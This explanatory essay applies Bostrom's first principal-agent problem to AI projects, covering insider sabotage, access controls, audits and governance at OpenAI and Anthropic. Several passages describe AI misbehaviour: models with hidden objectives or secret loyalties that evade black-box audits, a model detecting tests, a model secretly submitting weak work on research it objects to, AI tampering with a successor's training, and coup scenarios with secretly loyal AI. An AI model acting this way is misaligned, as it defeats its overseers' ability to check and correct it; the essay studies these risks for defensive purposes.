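# Bostrom's first principal-agent problem: how a sponsor makes sure that AI developers build what it wants

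## What the first principal-agent problem is and why Bostrom calls it ordinary

A principal-agent problem can arise whenever one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) to act on its behalf, as shareholders rely on managers and voters on politicians. The agent may have its own aims and usually knows things that the principal does not. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) applied this idea from economics to artificial intelligence. In the ninth chapter, he asks how anyone could control machines that surpass human brains in general intelligence, and he begins by separating two agency problems. In the first, whoever commissions the AI (the sponsor) must make sure that the people who build it (the developer) act in the sponsor's interest. In the second, the project must make sure that the finished system does not act against the project's interests.

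Bostrom spends nearly all of the chapter on the second problem. He covers the first in a single long paragraph and an endnote, because he regards it as a familiar difficulty with well-known remedies.

### Agency problems in economics

In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) defined an agency relationship as a contract under which one or more people (the principal) engage someone else (the agent) to perform a service for them and delegate some decision-making authority to that person. They argued that if both sides look after their own interests, there is good reason to expect that the agent will sometimes act against the principal's.

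LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, gives the example of a car owner and a mechanic. The owner wants only the necessary repairs, while the mechanic earns more by doing extra work. Laffont and Martimort (2001), in *The Theory of Incentives I*, point out that even if an agent had different aims, the principal could write a contract that controlled the agent perfectly as long as the agent had no private information. (Bostrom's reference for the economics is the 2002 edition of this textbook.) The problem therefore comes from information asymmetry. The mechanic knows whether the gearbox needs replacing, which economists call hidden knowledge, and can clean the old part while charging for a new one, which they call hidden action. Laffont and Martimort add a less familiar case, in which both parties know that the work was bad but no court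 can establish it.

The owner can pay a second garage to inspect the car. The mechanic can offer a guarantee and bear the cost of honouring it. Some unnecessary work will probably go undetected anyway. Jensen and Meckling called these costs monitoring expenditure, bonding expenditure and residual loss, and defined agency costs as their sum. They wrote that it is generally impossible to get an agent to make the best decisions for the principal at zero cost. A sensible car owner therefore stops paying for inspections once the next one would cost more than it saves, and accepts the remaining loss.

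### The sponsor's question

On page 127 Bostrom asks how the sponsor of a project to develop superintelligence can ensure that, if the project succeeds, the resulting system would realise the sponsor's goals. The sponsor could be a single individual, humanity as a whole, or anything in between. He divides the question into a generic part and a new part. The generic part arises only when the people who create the AI are not the people who commission it, so an inventor who works alone for private purposes faces only the new part.

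On the next page Bostrom sets the two problems side by side, roughly as follows.

| | First principal-agent problem | Second principal-agent problem |
|---|---|---|
| Who faces whom | Human and human: sponsor and developer | Human and superintelligence: project and system |
| Main phase | Development | Operation, and the "bootstrap" phase that leads up to it |
| Techniques | Standard management techniques | New techniques |

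Bostrom first uses "the control problem" to mean the sponsor's whole question, but a page later he uses it for the second part alone. Later writers mostly follow the narrower use.

The second problem calls for new techniques, in Bostrom's view, because observation stops working. Engineers test most technologies on a small scale and extend their use as confidence grows, but a system capable of strategic planning could behave well during the tests for its own reasons. A human spy can do that too, but the setting makes the human case more manageable. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, an online essay on how far the economics applies to AI agents, lists assumptions that most agency models share: courts can enforce the contract, the principal knows every action open to the agent, and the agent is no cleverer than the principal. The essay reports that a long search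 turned up only two papers in which the principal was the less rational party. These assumptions fit a hired programmer far better than a superintelligence, which is a decent argument for Bostrom's distinction between the two problems. The fit is still loose, because sponsors hire developers precisely for knowing more than they do, and a minister who commissions an AI system may have little idea of what an engineer could do to it.

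### From the voters to Dr. T. R. Eason

In an endnote on page 282, Bostrom shows that the first problem can recur several times within a single project. Suppose a majority of voters want their country to build a particular kind of superintelligence, and they elect a candidate who promises to do it. They may find it hard to hold the candidate to the promise. If the candidate keeps it and instructs the government to contract the work out, the officials responsible may have their own views, and may follow the letter of the instructions while ignoring the spirit. Even if the officials are faithful, the academic or industrial partners who take the contract may have a separate agenda.

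At the bottom of the chain, the director of one of the laboratories lies awake worrying about a technician, whom Bostrom names Dr. T. R. Eason, a pun on treason. Late one night, Eason slips into his office, logs in to the project's code and rewrites part of the goal system of the seed AI, the early version from which the superintelligence will grow. He changes its goal from serving humanity to serving Eason.

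Everyone between the voters and Eason is an agent to the people above and a principal to the people below. Jensen and Meckling had noticed the same thing in companies, where a manager who cannot perfectly control the divisional vice-presidents loses something as a result, and the same happens at every level below. They thought these relationships were harder to analyse than the one between shareholders and top managers, because explicit contracts specify less of what each side owes the other. Small risks also add up. If each of the four links in Bostrom's chain had an independent 95 per cent chance of holding (an invented figure, for illustration), the voters would get what they asked for only about 81 per cent of the time.

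Some links would fail faster and less visibly than others, though. A government usually drifts away from its promise over months, through decisions that many people see, whereas Eason needs only one night and a few lines of code. Progress on the second principal-agent problem would not help against him, because a system that dependably pursues the goal written into it would dependably serve Eason.

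### The case for calling it ordinary

Bostrom writes that the first problem is not unique to AI projects, that such problems are "ubiquitous in human economic and political interactions", and that people have many ways of dealing with them. He does not use the word "ordinary" himself.

The claim that the problem is ubiquitous is hard to dispute. Jensen and Meckling found it in universities, cooperatives, government bureaus, unions, the performing arts and the property market, and in all cooperative effort, including work on their own paper. The problem is also old, as Laffont and Martimort show by retelling a complaint that Adam Smith reported in 1776. French landowners complained that their tenants, who farmed with the owner's cattle, used the animals for carting whenever they could, because they kept all the profit from carting but had to give up half the harvest.

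Bostrom names three measures that could minimise the risk of a disloyal employee sabotaging or subverting the project: careful background checks on key personnel, a good version-control system (software that records each change to the code), and intensive oversight by several monitors and auditors who work independently of one another. All three are monitoring in Jensen and Meckling's terms, which cover operating rules as well as observation. Background checks address hidden knowledge, since applicants know their own loyalties and the employer does not, while the other two address hidden action. Bostrom does not mention the other classic tool, tying the agent's pay to the principal's success.

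Bostrom acknowledges that safeguards require more staff, complicate recruitment, hinder creativity and stifle independent and critical thought, any of which could slow a project down. A project with a tight budget, or one that believes it is in a close race, may skimp on safeguards, which he says could result in "potentially catastrophic" failures of the first type.

### How the stakes change the answer

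What an Eason stands to gain partly determines whether remedies that work on ordinary employees would also stop him. A small calculation, which is not part of Bostrom's argument, illustrates this.

An insider is thinking about subverting the project. If nobody notices in time, the insider gains G. If somebody does, which happens with probability q, the insider gains nothing and loses P: a job, a career, perhaps some years of freedom. The expected payoff is (1 − q)G − qP. The attempt stops being worthwhile when this falls to zero or below, and rearranging gives the condition

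q ≥ G / (G + P).

Suppose the punishment P is 4. A 0.2 chance of detection is then enough to deter an insider who could gain 1, say by selling a trade secret, but deterring an insider who could gain 100 takes a chance of about 0.96. Heavier punishment could in principle deter the second insider too, but if the chance of detection stayed at 0.2, P would have to rise from 4 to 400.

Neither the punishment nor the chance of detection is easy to raise that far. Laffont and Martimort analyse a principal who can pay for audits and punish an agent whose report turns out to be false. The principal does best to set the punishment as high as possible, but it can't exceed some limit, such as the value of everything the agent owns. Laffont and Martimort also assume that each further increase in the chance of detection costs more than the last, and that this cost rises without limit as detection approaches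 certainty. Committing to audits is also difficult. If the audits work, nobody lies, and the principal has no reason to go on paying for them, as a sponsor might find after three years of clean audits. But an agent who expects the audits to stop will start lying again.

The timing of detection also matters, because Laffont and Martimort assume that a court can impose the penalty. Bostrom writes on page 131 that legal and economic sanctions cannot restrain an AI system with a decisive strategic advantage, by which he means a lead big enough for world domination. The same is presumably true of a person whom such a system obeys. So q can include only detection that comes before the system gains such a lead, since a court may no longer be able to impose the penalty if an auditor finds Eason's edit a year later.

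The calculation assumes an insider who is more self-interested than most people. Plenty of engineers would refuse Eason's prize however low the risk, and Laffont and Martimort grant that social norms guide behaviour alongside private incentives. Background checks are an attempt to hire engineers who would refuse. But in a large project, one exception is enough for the problem to arise, and someone who acts out of conviction may hardly count P as a loss.

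Bostrom could reply that the problem is ordinary in kind, because it involves a person with private aims and a chance to act unobserved, a situation every employer knows. He never says that the stakes are ordinary, and his phrase about catastrophic failures implies that they are not. This reply seems to justify the classification, but it gives less support to the comfort a reader might take from "standard management techniques apply", because employers normally decide how much to check based on what they stand to lose. The car owner can live with a residual loss, but a sponsor whose residual loss might include a superintelligence in Eason's service would have to keep paying for checks long after any normal business had stopped.

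### How Danaher and LaCroix read the distinction

Some early readers accepted that the first problem was ordinary. John Danaher, a legal scholar who summarised the chapter in August 2014 for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), imagined wealthy backers or governments hiring a team of AI engineers. He called their position a standard principal-agent problem that might pose difficulties, "but nothing too unusual". He used the name "control problem" only for the second problem and traced the existential risk to a failure to solve it, whereas Bostrom thinks the first problem could also lead to catastrophe. *Superintelligence 13*, a post for an online reading group on the book, likewise calls the first problem "well known" and moves on. In the comments, a political scientist objected that many participants were assuming that all AI designers would behave in similar, benign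 ways.

LaCroix brings the two problems closer together. In his view they have the same formal structure, and not merely a resemblance, since information asymmetry drives both. He adds that a shared structure does not guarantee shared solutions, so he can accept Bostrom's contrast between standard and new techniques. His more surprising claim is that a conflict of aims is neither sufficient nor necessary for an agency problem. It is not sufficient because a fully informed principal could write a contract that removes the agent's reason to stray. In the calculation above, full information means q = 1, and the condition then holds however large G is. (This still requires someone able to enforce the contract, and LaCroix concedes that the economic model is an idealisation.)

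He uses a toy case to show that a conflict of interest is not necessary either. The principal picks a number, the agent has to guess it, and both receive a payoff only if the guess is correct. Their interests coincide completely, but the agent will usually guess wrong. In Bostrom's chain, a laboratory full of loyal people could similarly build something the voters did not want, because nobody had told them clearly enough what the voters wanted. Background checks, version control and audits for sabotage would not detect this problem.

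## Keeping one insider from changing the system

A sponsor has four chances to stop someone like Dr. Eason: when the project hires him, when he tries to open the code, when he submits his change, and when somebody examines the finished system. Bostrom's three measures cover these points in outline, and Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, supply much of the detail for current systems. They define integrity as an AI system's freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications. They argue that it gets too little attention compared with preventing theft and with keeping systems running, which companies already have a commercial reason to do.

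Eason rewrote a goal in the code. Current AI models learn their behaviour from training data, so besides the code, a sponsor has to protect the data, the filters that clean it, the weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it behaves) and the finished model's instructions. Version control for code covers only part of what needs protecting.

### Vetting staff

Background checks catch applicants with, for example, a false CV or a record of theft. They do little to stop someone who has a clean record or who turns against the employer later. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, list several people who misused positions of trust in and around the US government. Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official, gave counterintelligence information to a hostile state and hid it for decades. Ana Montes was a senior Cuba analyst at the Defense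 Intelligence Agency, and Edward Snowden was a contractor for the National Security Agency. All three had clearance from agencies with far more power to investigate people than an AI company has. The US government now vets cleared staff continuously, which should help catch people who change after they are hired, but not those who hide it well.

Vetting also casts suspicion on loyal people. Suppose that one employee in 1,000 is disloyal, and that a screening method flags 90 per cent of disloyal people and 2 per cent of loyal ones. Screening 1,000 employees would flag about 21 of them, of whom about 20 would be loyal. The project would have to investigate or lose those loyal employees to have a good chance of removing the disloyal one.

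It can be hard to tell whether an insider is loyal, even after an arrest. In October 2026 the US Department of Justice announced a charge against an OpenAI engineer (*Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*). The company had found a hidden recorder plugged into a television in an executive conference room, about two days after it was installed. Prosecutors allege that the engineer, who had no authority to attend meetings there, installed it. In November a judge released him on $1 million bail and said that prosecutors had no "spy story", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

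If the allegation is true, an employee betrayed his employer's trust to learn its secrets, though it would still be unclear whom he did it for. He is accused of eavesdropping, not of trying to alter a model. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) report in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* that researchers took the case as a reason for AI companies to control employees' access to sensitive information more tightly.

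### Limiting who can alter the system

Suppose that 1,000 people can each alter the system alone, and that each has a 0.1 per cent chance of being disloyal, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are loyal is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 37 per cent. So the chance that at least one is disloyal is about 63 per cent. For n people and a probability p, the formula is

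P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the project cuts the list to 20 people, the chance falls to about 2 per cent. If it also requires two people to make any change, an attack takes two disloyal people among the 20, and the formula becomes

P(at least two) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹,

which comes to about 0.02 per cent.

Better vetting achieves much less in this example. With 1,000 people, halving p would only cut the risk from 63 to 39 per cent. To match the effect of cutting the list to 20, vetting would have to reduce p to about one in 50,000, and it's hard to see how a sponsor could confirm that it had.

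Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers restrict who can modify training data, and require several people to approve any change to the data or its filters and the release of any new model. They also suggest dividing the work on filters between teams so that no single insider understands the whole process. They acknowledge that this division makes people less productive, could make the filters worse, and concentrates power in the few who do know the whole process.

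That last drawback can be serious. In one case that Pistillo and colleagues cite, Terry Childs, the principal network engineer in San Francisco's telecommunications department, used his legitimate administrative access to the city's network to deny the city control of parts of it. By the formula above, a list with one name is the safest, at 0.1 per cent, but it leaves the sponsor dependent on that one person.

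The formula also assumes that disloyalty occurs at random. A foreign intelligence service would find out who was on the list and target those people. Money and pressure might raise each person's chance of being disloyal to, for example, 5 per cent.

| Who can alter the system | If p is 0.1% | If p is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people, each acting alone | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 20 people, each acting alone | 2% | 64% |
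| 20 people, with two needed for a change | 0.02% | 26% |

Twenty people targeted by a recruiter therefore pose about as much risk as 1,000 whom nobody has approached. A short list still helps because a project can watch and protect 20 people much more closely than 1,000, but a recruiter can also use the list to choose whom to approach.

Collusion undermines the two-person figure in particular, because one disloyal employee might persuade, bribe or deceive another. If the chance of success were one in ten, the risk would be about a tenth of 2 per cent, or 0.2 per cent, ten times the original figure. The risk could also be lower than estimated, since a colleague might report the approach, and two disloyal people on the list might want different things or never find out about each other. Recruitment still seems the bigger worry, because an outside recruiter could put two people in touch and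 give them the same aim.

### Recording and reviewing every change

A rule that two people must approve each change works only if the second one pays attention. Suppose that reviewers approve one change in four without reading it properly. A lone insider among the 20 then succeeds on the first attempt a quarter of the time, so the risk is about 0.5 per cent instead of 0.02 per cent. If the insider can choose the reviewer, or try again after a rejection, the risk rises back towards 2 per cent and the second approval adds little protection.

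Sponsors can at least measure how careless reviewers are. Banerjee and Aarne recommend testing data filters by planting known bad samples and seeing whether the filters catch them. A project could test its human reviewers the same way by adding a few deliberately faulty changes to their queue. The reviewers might resent it, and the project would need to keep the faulty changes from going live.

Review can stop a bad change before it takes effect, while records mostly help afterwards, by letting investigators trace who did what. They also raise the chance of detection in the deterrence condition. Insiders must not be able to edit the records, so Banerjee and Aarne recommend tamper-proof logs and write-once storage. The logs should show every change to the training data and, for each release, who approved it, what tests the developer ran and how the model was supposed to behave.

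A finished model is fairly easy to check against such records. The developer computes a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file does) of the approved weights and regularly compares it with the hash of the model in use. This would expose a swap, but not a change that somebody made before approval. During training the weights change constantly, so there is no fixed version to compare them with. The developer could save a full snapshot at every step, but Banerjee and Aarne expect this to take an impractical amount of storage. They want research on training runs that an auditor could repeat exactly. They also say that many of their measures slow work down enough to deter companies from adopting them.

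Records may also be less useful than a sponsor would hope, because the law may not cover every insider. Banerjee and Aarne think US espionage law clearly covers an insider who works for a foreign government. For other insiders, prosecutors would probably rely on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but as far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no court has tested whether it applies to an employee who subverts a model through legitimate access.

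In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, started bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, the standing instructions that the chatbot receives along with a user's question. The company said that the change, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which violated xAI's policies, and that it had circumvented the company's code review.

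The company said it would publish Grok's prompts on the software site GitHub, so that the public could comment on every change. It also said it would add checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that its automated systems missed. Publication is an easy way to get more reviewers, but outsiders have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use. It also works much better for prompts than for weights, which are long lists of numbers to most readers.

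The case shows that someone could change the behaviour of a widely used product without approval. In a similar case three months earlier, Grok suppressed results saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation, as Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee who "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" had made the change without asking anyone, according to Newsday (2025).

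Neither case proves disloyalty. After the May incident, xAI named nobody and gave no motive, and VentureBeat considered a political stunt, a disgruntled employee and a failed experiment all possible. Newsday pointed out that Grok's replies echoed Musk's views, so it isn't clear whose wishes the change went against. A leader who misuses the project is a different problem from a rogue employee. Luck may also have helped people detect the change. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, told a reporter that whoever made it seemed to have made a mistake that caused the answer to come up far more often than intended.

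### Auditing the result

Unlike the other defences, an audit of the finished model could catch a harmful change even if two colluding insiders had approved it. Auditors can study only how the model responds to questions and tasks (a black-box audit), or also examine its weights and internal workings (a white-box audit). Banerjee and Aarne recommend automated tests of both kinds on every saved version of a model, and consider black-box tests inadequate on their own. Thorough audits are expensive because the largest models have hundreds of billions or trillions of weights.

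In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tested how well audits work. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective of doing whatever it believed would score well with reward models, the automated judges that developers use in training. Four teams then examined the model without knowing its objective or how it was trained. Three teams found the objective, using tests of the model's behaviour, searches of its training data and tools for picking out concepts in its internal activity. The fourth team, which could only question the model and had no access to its weights or training data, failed.

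Three out of four is encouraging, but the teams knew there was something to find. A sponsor's auditors usually would not, and after a week without results they would have to decide whether the model was clean or they had missed something. The planted objective was also a general habit of pleasing the judges, which probably shows up in more situations than loyalty to one person would. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that black-box audits rarely detected a secret loyalty (a hidden disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or group) that was active only in narrow circumstances, although checks of the training data did better.

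Both studies suggest that the contract with the developer should give the sponsor's auditors access to the weights and training data, since a right to query the finished model may not be enough. This would make the auditors insiders too, but they only need to read the data and weights, so the project can give them access without letting them change anything.

A sponsor that still can't be sure about a model can limit what the model can do. Banerjee and Aarne suggest giving it narrow tasks in an isolated environment, with monitoring that can block harmful actions. They also suggest that a government could buy AI systems from several developers and use them to check one another's work, so that an insider at one company would no longer be enough to compromise it.

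### When the developer is an AI system

Bostrom's first problem concerns conflicts between humans, but AI systems now do part of the developers' work. Banerjee and Aarne cite Boris Cherny, the creator of the programming tool Claude Code, who reported that AI had written all of his code contributions in December 2025. They warn that a model with aims of its own might tamper with the training of its successor. Such a model falls under Bostrom's second problem, which concerns machines, but it also raises the first because it does a developer's job.

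Pistillo and colleagues argue that organisations should treat AI models in sensitive roles as possible insiders. They use definitions from US government policy, in which an insider is someone with authorised access and insider risk is the chance that this access leads to harm, intentionally or not. An AI model can have such access and pose such a risk. But most existing rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", so programmes that monitor human staff may not cover AI models. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing each model in the kind of setting where it will work, monitoring it continuously, and adding controls in case testing and monitoring fail. Much of their evidence comes from artificial tests, and they acknowledge that models may behave differently in real use.

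The first of these recommendations, roughly a background check for AI, has already proved difficult to carry out. In September 2026 the AI publication Transformer reported that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, could detect when it was being tested. Apollo Research, which had early access to the model, concluded that this made its own tests less useful.

Pistillo and colleagues call the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. That seems too strong, because people don't come in identical copies. Suppose 20 copies of one model replace the 20 trusted employees, and the model has the same 0.1 per cent chance of being disloyal as each employee. (Nobody has a good basis for that number.) The copies share the same weights, so most likely either all of them are loyal or none are. The chance of at least one disloyal insider falls from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent,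 but the chance of at least two rises from 0.02 per cent to 0.1 per cent. Requiring a second copy to approve each change would then add almost no protection against disloyalty. The second approval would have to come from a human or a different developer's model.

The threat of punishment may not carry over from people to AI models either. A model that is caught faces retraining or withdrawal from use, and it is unclear how much these outcomes would deter it.

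A model could also fail its developer without tampering with anything. For example, if it objects to some of the research it is assigned, it could submit weak results and present them as its best effort instead of refusing openly.

This would be hidden action like the mechanic's, and much harder to spot than Eason's edit, because there would be no unauthorised change for a reviewer to find. The developer could give the model pairs of equally hard tasks that differ only in their stated purpose, and check whether it does worse for one purpose than the other. An employer could run much the same test on human staff, although they might notice that they were getting every job twice.

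## Keeping the developer's leaders to the sponsor's purpose

The developer's leaders are in charge of the defences against Dr. Eason. They decide who gets vetted, who may approve a change and what the auditors see, but they are also agents in Bostrom's chain, with aims of their own. A chief executive who wanted to redirect the project could order the change as a new strategy instead of making it secretly. The staff would carry it out, and the version-control system would record a properly approved change.

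The sponsor therefore needs a check on the leaders that the leaders do not control. It can keep the power to dismiss them, appoint guardians to enforce a charter, set limits by contract, send in outside auditors, or protect employees who report misconduct. Dismissal looks like the strongest of these, and OpenAI's board tried it in November 2023.

### The power to dismiss

OpenAI began as a nonprofit with a mission to build safe AI that helps humanity. By 2023 it was a fast-growing business, but the nonprofit's board still controlled it, as the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* explains. Microsoft had invested $13 billion but had no vote on the board. If humanity was OpenAI's sponsor, the directors were humanity's representatives. They had the legal power to fire the chief executive.

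On 17 November they used it to dismiss Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recalls in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned as the company's president.

More of their reasons came out in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had sat on the board, testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the directors that Altman had shown a "consistent pattern of lying", RTÉ reported. Helen Toner, another former director, described "a pattern of behavior" with no single cause, according to Newsday. Altman blamed misunderstandings and told the court, "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

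Fortune (2024) reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, openly backed Altman, and Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft too, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). Four days after the dismissal, Altman was chief executive again, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

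Nobody had legally overruled the board. OpenAI reported that WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the affair, found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion. But the staff and Microsoft had changed what the board could achieve by firing Altman. The directors had meant to choose between OpenAI with Altman and OpenAI without him. By the following week, the alternative to taking him back was a nearly empty OpenAI, with Altman running much the same team at Microsoft, where the nonprofit would have had no say. For a director who distrusted Altman, that was probably worse than never having fired him.

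This weakens deterrence as well. In the earlier condition for deterring an insider, q was the chance of detection. For a leader, q must be the chance that the board detects the misconduct and can enforce the punishment. If a board would notice misconduct 80 per cent of the time, but only one dismissal in four would survive a staff revolt, q is 0.2. A q of 0.2 was enough to deter the insider who could gain 1 from selling a trade secret, but far too low to deter the one who could gain 100.

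The directors may have handled Altman's removal badly. WilmerHale found that they had rushed the decision, given key stakeholders no warning, held no full inquiry and not let Altman answer their concerns. It also concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal", and that the cause was a loss of trust rather than worries about product safety. Directors who had set out their evidence in public might have kept more of the staff. But a warning would also have given Altman time to rally his supporters, so a sponsor can't solve the problem through better procedure alone. It would do better to prepare in advance, for example by having a deputy whom the staff respect and establishing clear ownership of the weights and computers.

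### Charters and guardians

In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised its commercial side as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 per cent of it. Under a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general, the Foundation can appoint and remove every director, Stokel-Walker reports, and its Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Normally, though, Altman or someone designated in his place decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and an approved model is released unless the committee intervenes.

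Because a public official is party to the memorandum, OpenAI's leaders cannot quietly drop it. But nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board, so the directors are mostly supervising themselves. Two exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and sits only on the Foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board as an observer without a vote. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that outsiders can hardly judge how well such a company is governed, because it has to publish so little.

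Gioino reports a different objection from Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, who think guardians who can override investors tend to defeat their own purpose. Their main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice-cream company in 2000, it accepted independent directors with power to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli licensee. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions in market value. In 2022 it gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories Israel controls, which the directors had tried to prevent. Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI, where Altman stayed and the directors who worried about safety left. He doubts that the 2025 structure constrains the guardians any better.

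Fried preferred the arrangement at Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, because a large majority of its investors could abolish the guardians, who would therefore avoid going too far. That argument is sensible for an investor but should reassure a sponsor with a public purpose less, since investors would be most tempted to abolish the guardians when that purpose was costing them money.

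Anthropic has since changed who holds the votes. Its *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed with the US securities regulator on 26 October before selling shares to the public, describes two special shares. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company, holds one and uses it to elect and remove a majority of the directors (four of seven). A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds the other, which carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Neither share carries any right to profits.

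*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the filing denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. They therefore influence a decision about Claude mainly by choosing the directors who oversee the people making it. The trust can also lose its board majority by accident, when one of its seats is vacant. In early October one of its four seats was empty, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the rules at the time, the chief executive broke ties.

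The trust can also be overruled. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule it if the employees support them. Two founders are the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the president, Daniela Amodei, who also chairs the board. So the leaders whom the trust is supposed to hold to the mission have much of the power needed to overrule the trust.

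The founders do face some limits on their voting power, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. If most of them cannot agree how to vote their share, it follows the split among public shareholders. Their voting power lapses once fewer than three of the seven have remained for 90 days. Each founder has also pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stake. A sponsor who trusted the founders more than the stock market might well prefer this arrangement, but it would be relying on their character, and a control structure is supposed to make that unnecessary.

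| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Directors it chooses | All | Four of seven |
| Financial stake | 26 per cent | None |
| Power over releases | Its safety committee can halt them | Only through the directors it chooses |
| Main weakness | Most of its directors also sit on the company's board | The founders and employees together can overrule it |

The trust has not yet faced a serious conflict. If its directors fired Anthropic's chief executive, the staff could threaten to quit, as OpenAI's staff did, and the share structure would not prevent this.

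### Contract terms when the sponsor is a state

A government that buys AI from a company usually has no seat on the company's board, so it has to rely on the contract. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense got into a dispute with Anthropic over how the military could use Claude. The department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

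The department argued that Congress, the courts and elected officials decide what the military may do. It said a supplier with a veto over lawful uses would insert itself into the chain of command, and commanders could not depend on its product. In a public statement that February, Dario Amodei accepted that military decisions belong to the government, but argued that current models were too unreliable to run weapons without human involvement. He also argued that the law had fallen behind the technology, because AI can assemble scattered, legally purchased data into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

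Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sanctioned Anthropic under two supply-chain laws, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. Even if Anthropic defeated the sanctions in court, the department would not have to accept the company's terms, because it could still choose a supplier with fewer conditions.

The department's position has some force as a complaint about agency, because a sponsor that cannot direct what it pays for loses part of the benefit of paying. But the department is itself an agent of the voters, and Anthropic was in effect refusing the department's instruction in order to protect them. Nobody had consulted the voters, though, and they had not elected Anthropic.

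The limits in this case were at least easy to state. A contract could also forbid the developer's leaders from building a secret loyalty into the system, but the sponsor would have to prove a breach in court. That may be impossible even if both parties know what happened, a problem that Laffont and Martimort added to hidden knowledge and hidden action.

### Leaders who make the AI loyal to themselves

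Altman got his job back because the staff supported him. A leader whose staff were AI systems might not need anyone's support. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar observe that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers who can refuse to cooperate. They warn that AI systems able to do those jobs would remove this check if the systems obeyed only one person.

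In their coup scenario, a company's chief executive replaces senior engineers with AI systems that follow any legal instruction. Some of the remaining engineers ask for stricter ethical limits, but management replies that these would hurt productivity. The chief executive then tells the AI workforce to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him or her, and that generation does the same to the one after it. Eventually the company sells the armed forces a system that passes the security tests and later helps the chief executive seize power.

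In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson says that disloyalty in 10 per cent of systems might be enough for a coup if the other 90 per cent were built to do nothing during a constitutional crisis.

Davidson and colleagues propose remedies for both developers and governments. Developers' AI systems should refuse to help with coups or to insert secret loyalties, and outside groups should test whether they refuse. Auditors should examine the models, training data and training code, and security measures should hold even against senior executives. Developers should also share their most capable systems with several independent parties. Governments should build up their own technical expertise, buy military AI from more than one supplier, and make sure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup.

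Davidson and colleagues concede that a leader powerful enough to be dangerous could remove many of these safeguards. But they argue that a chief executive cannot remove government oversight alone, and that some leaders will consider seizing power only if they see an easy opportunity. The second argument seems better. It makes early safeguards worthwhile even if a determined leader could remove them, because someone would have to start removing them while there were still human colleagues to notice.

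The scenario is also open to doubt because it requires AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, and a leader who could reliably control it. Davidson and colleagues respond that the public would not be safe even if a leader could not reliably control the AI, because the leader might stage a coup with systems that only appeared loyal and then lose power to them.

Sharing powerful systems is harder to defend, because the earlier calculations supported giving access to only a few people. Davidson and colleagues want more parties to have access so that no leader can monopolise it. A sponsor can partly reconcile the two by letting many parties use and inspect a system but very few alter it, though anyone who can use a dangerous system can still misuse it.

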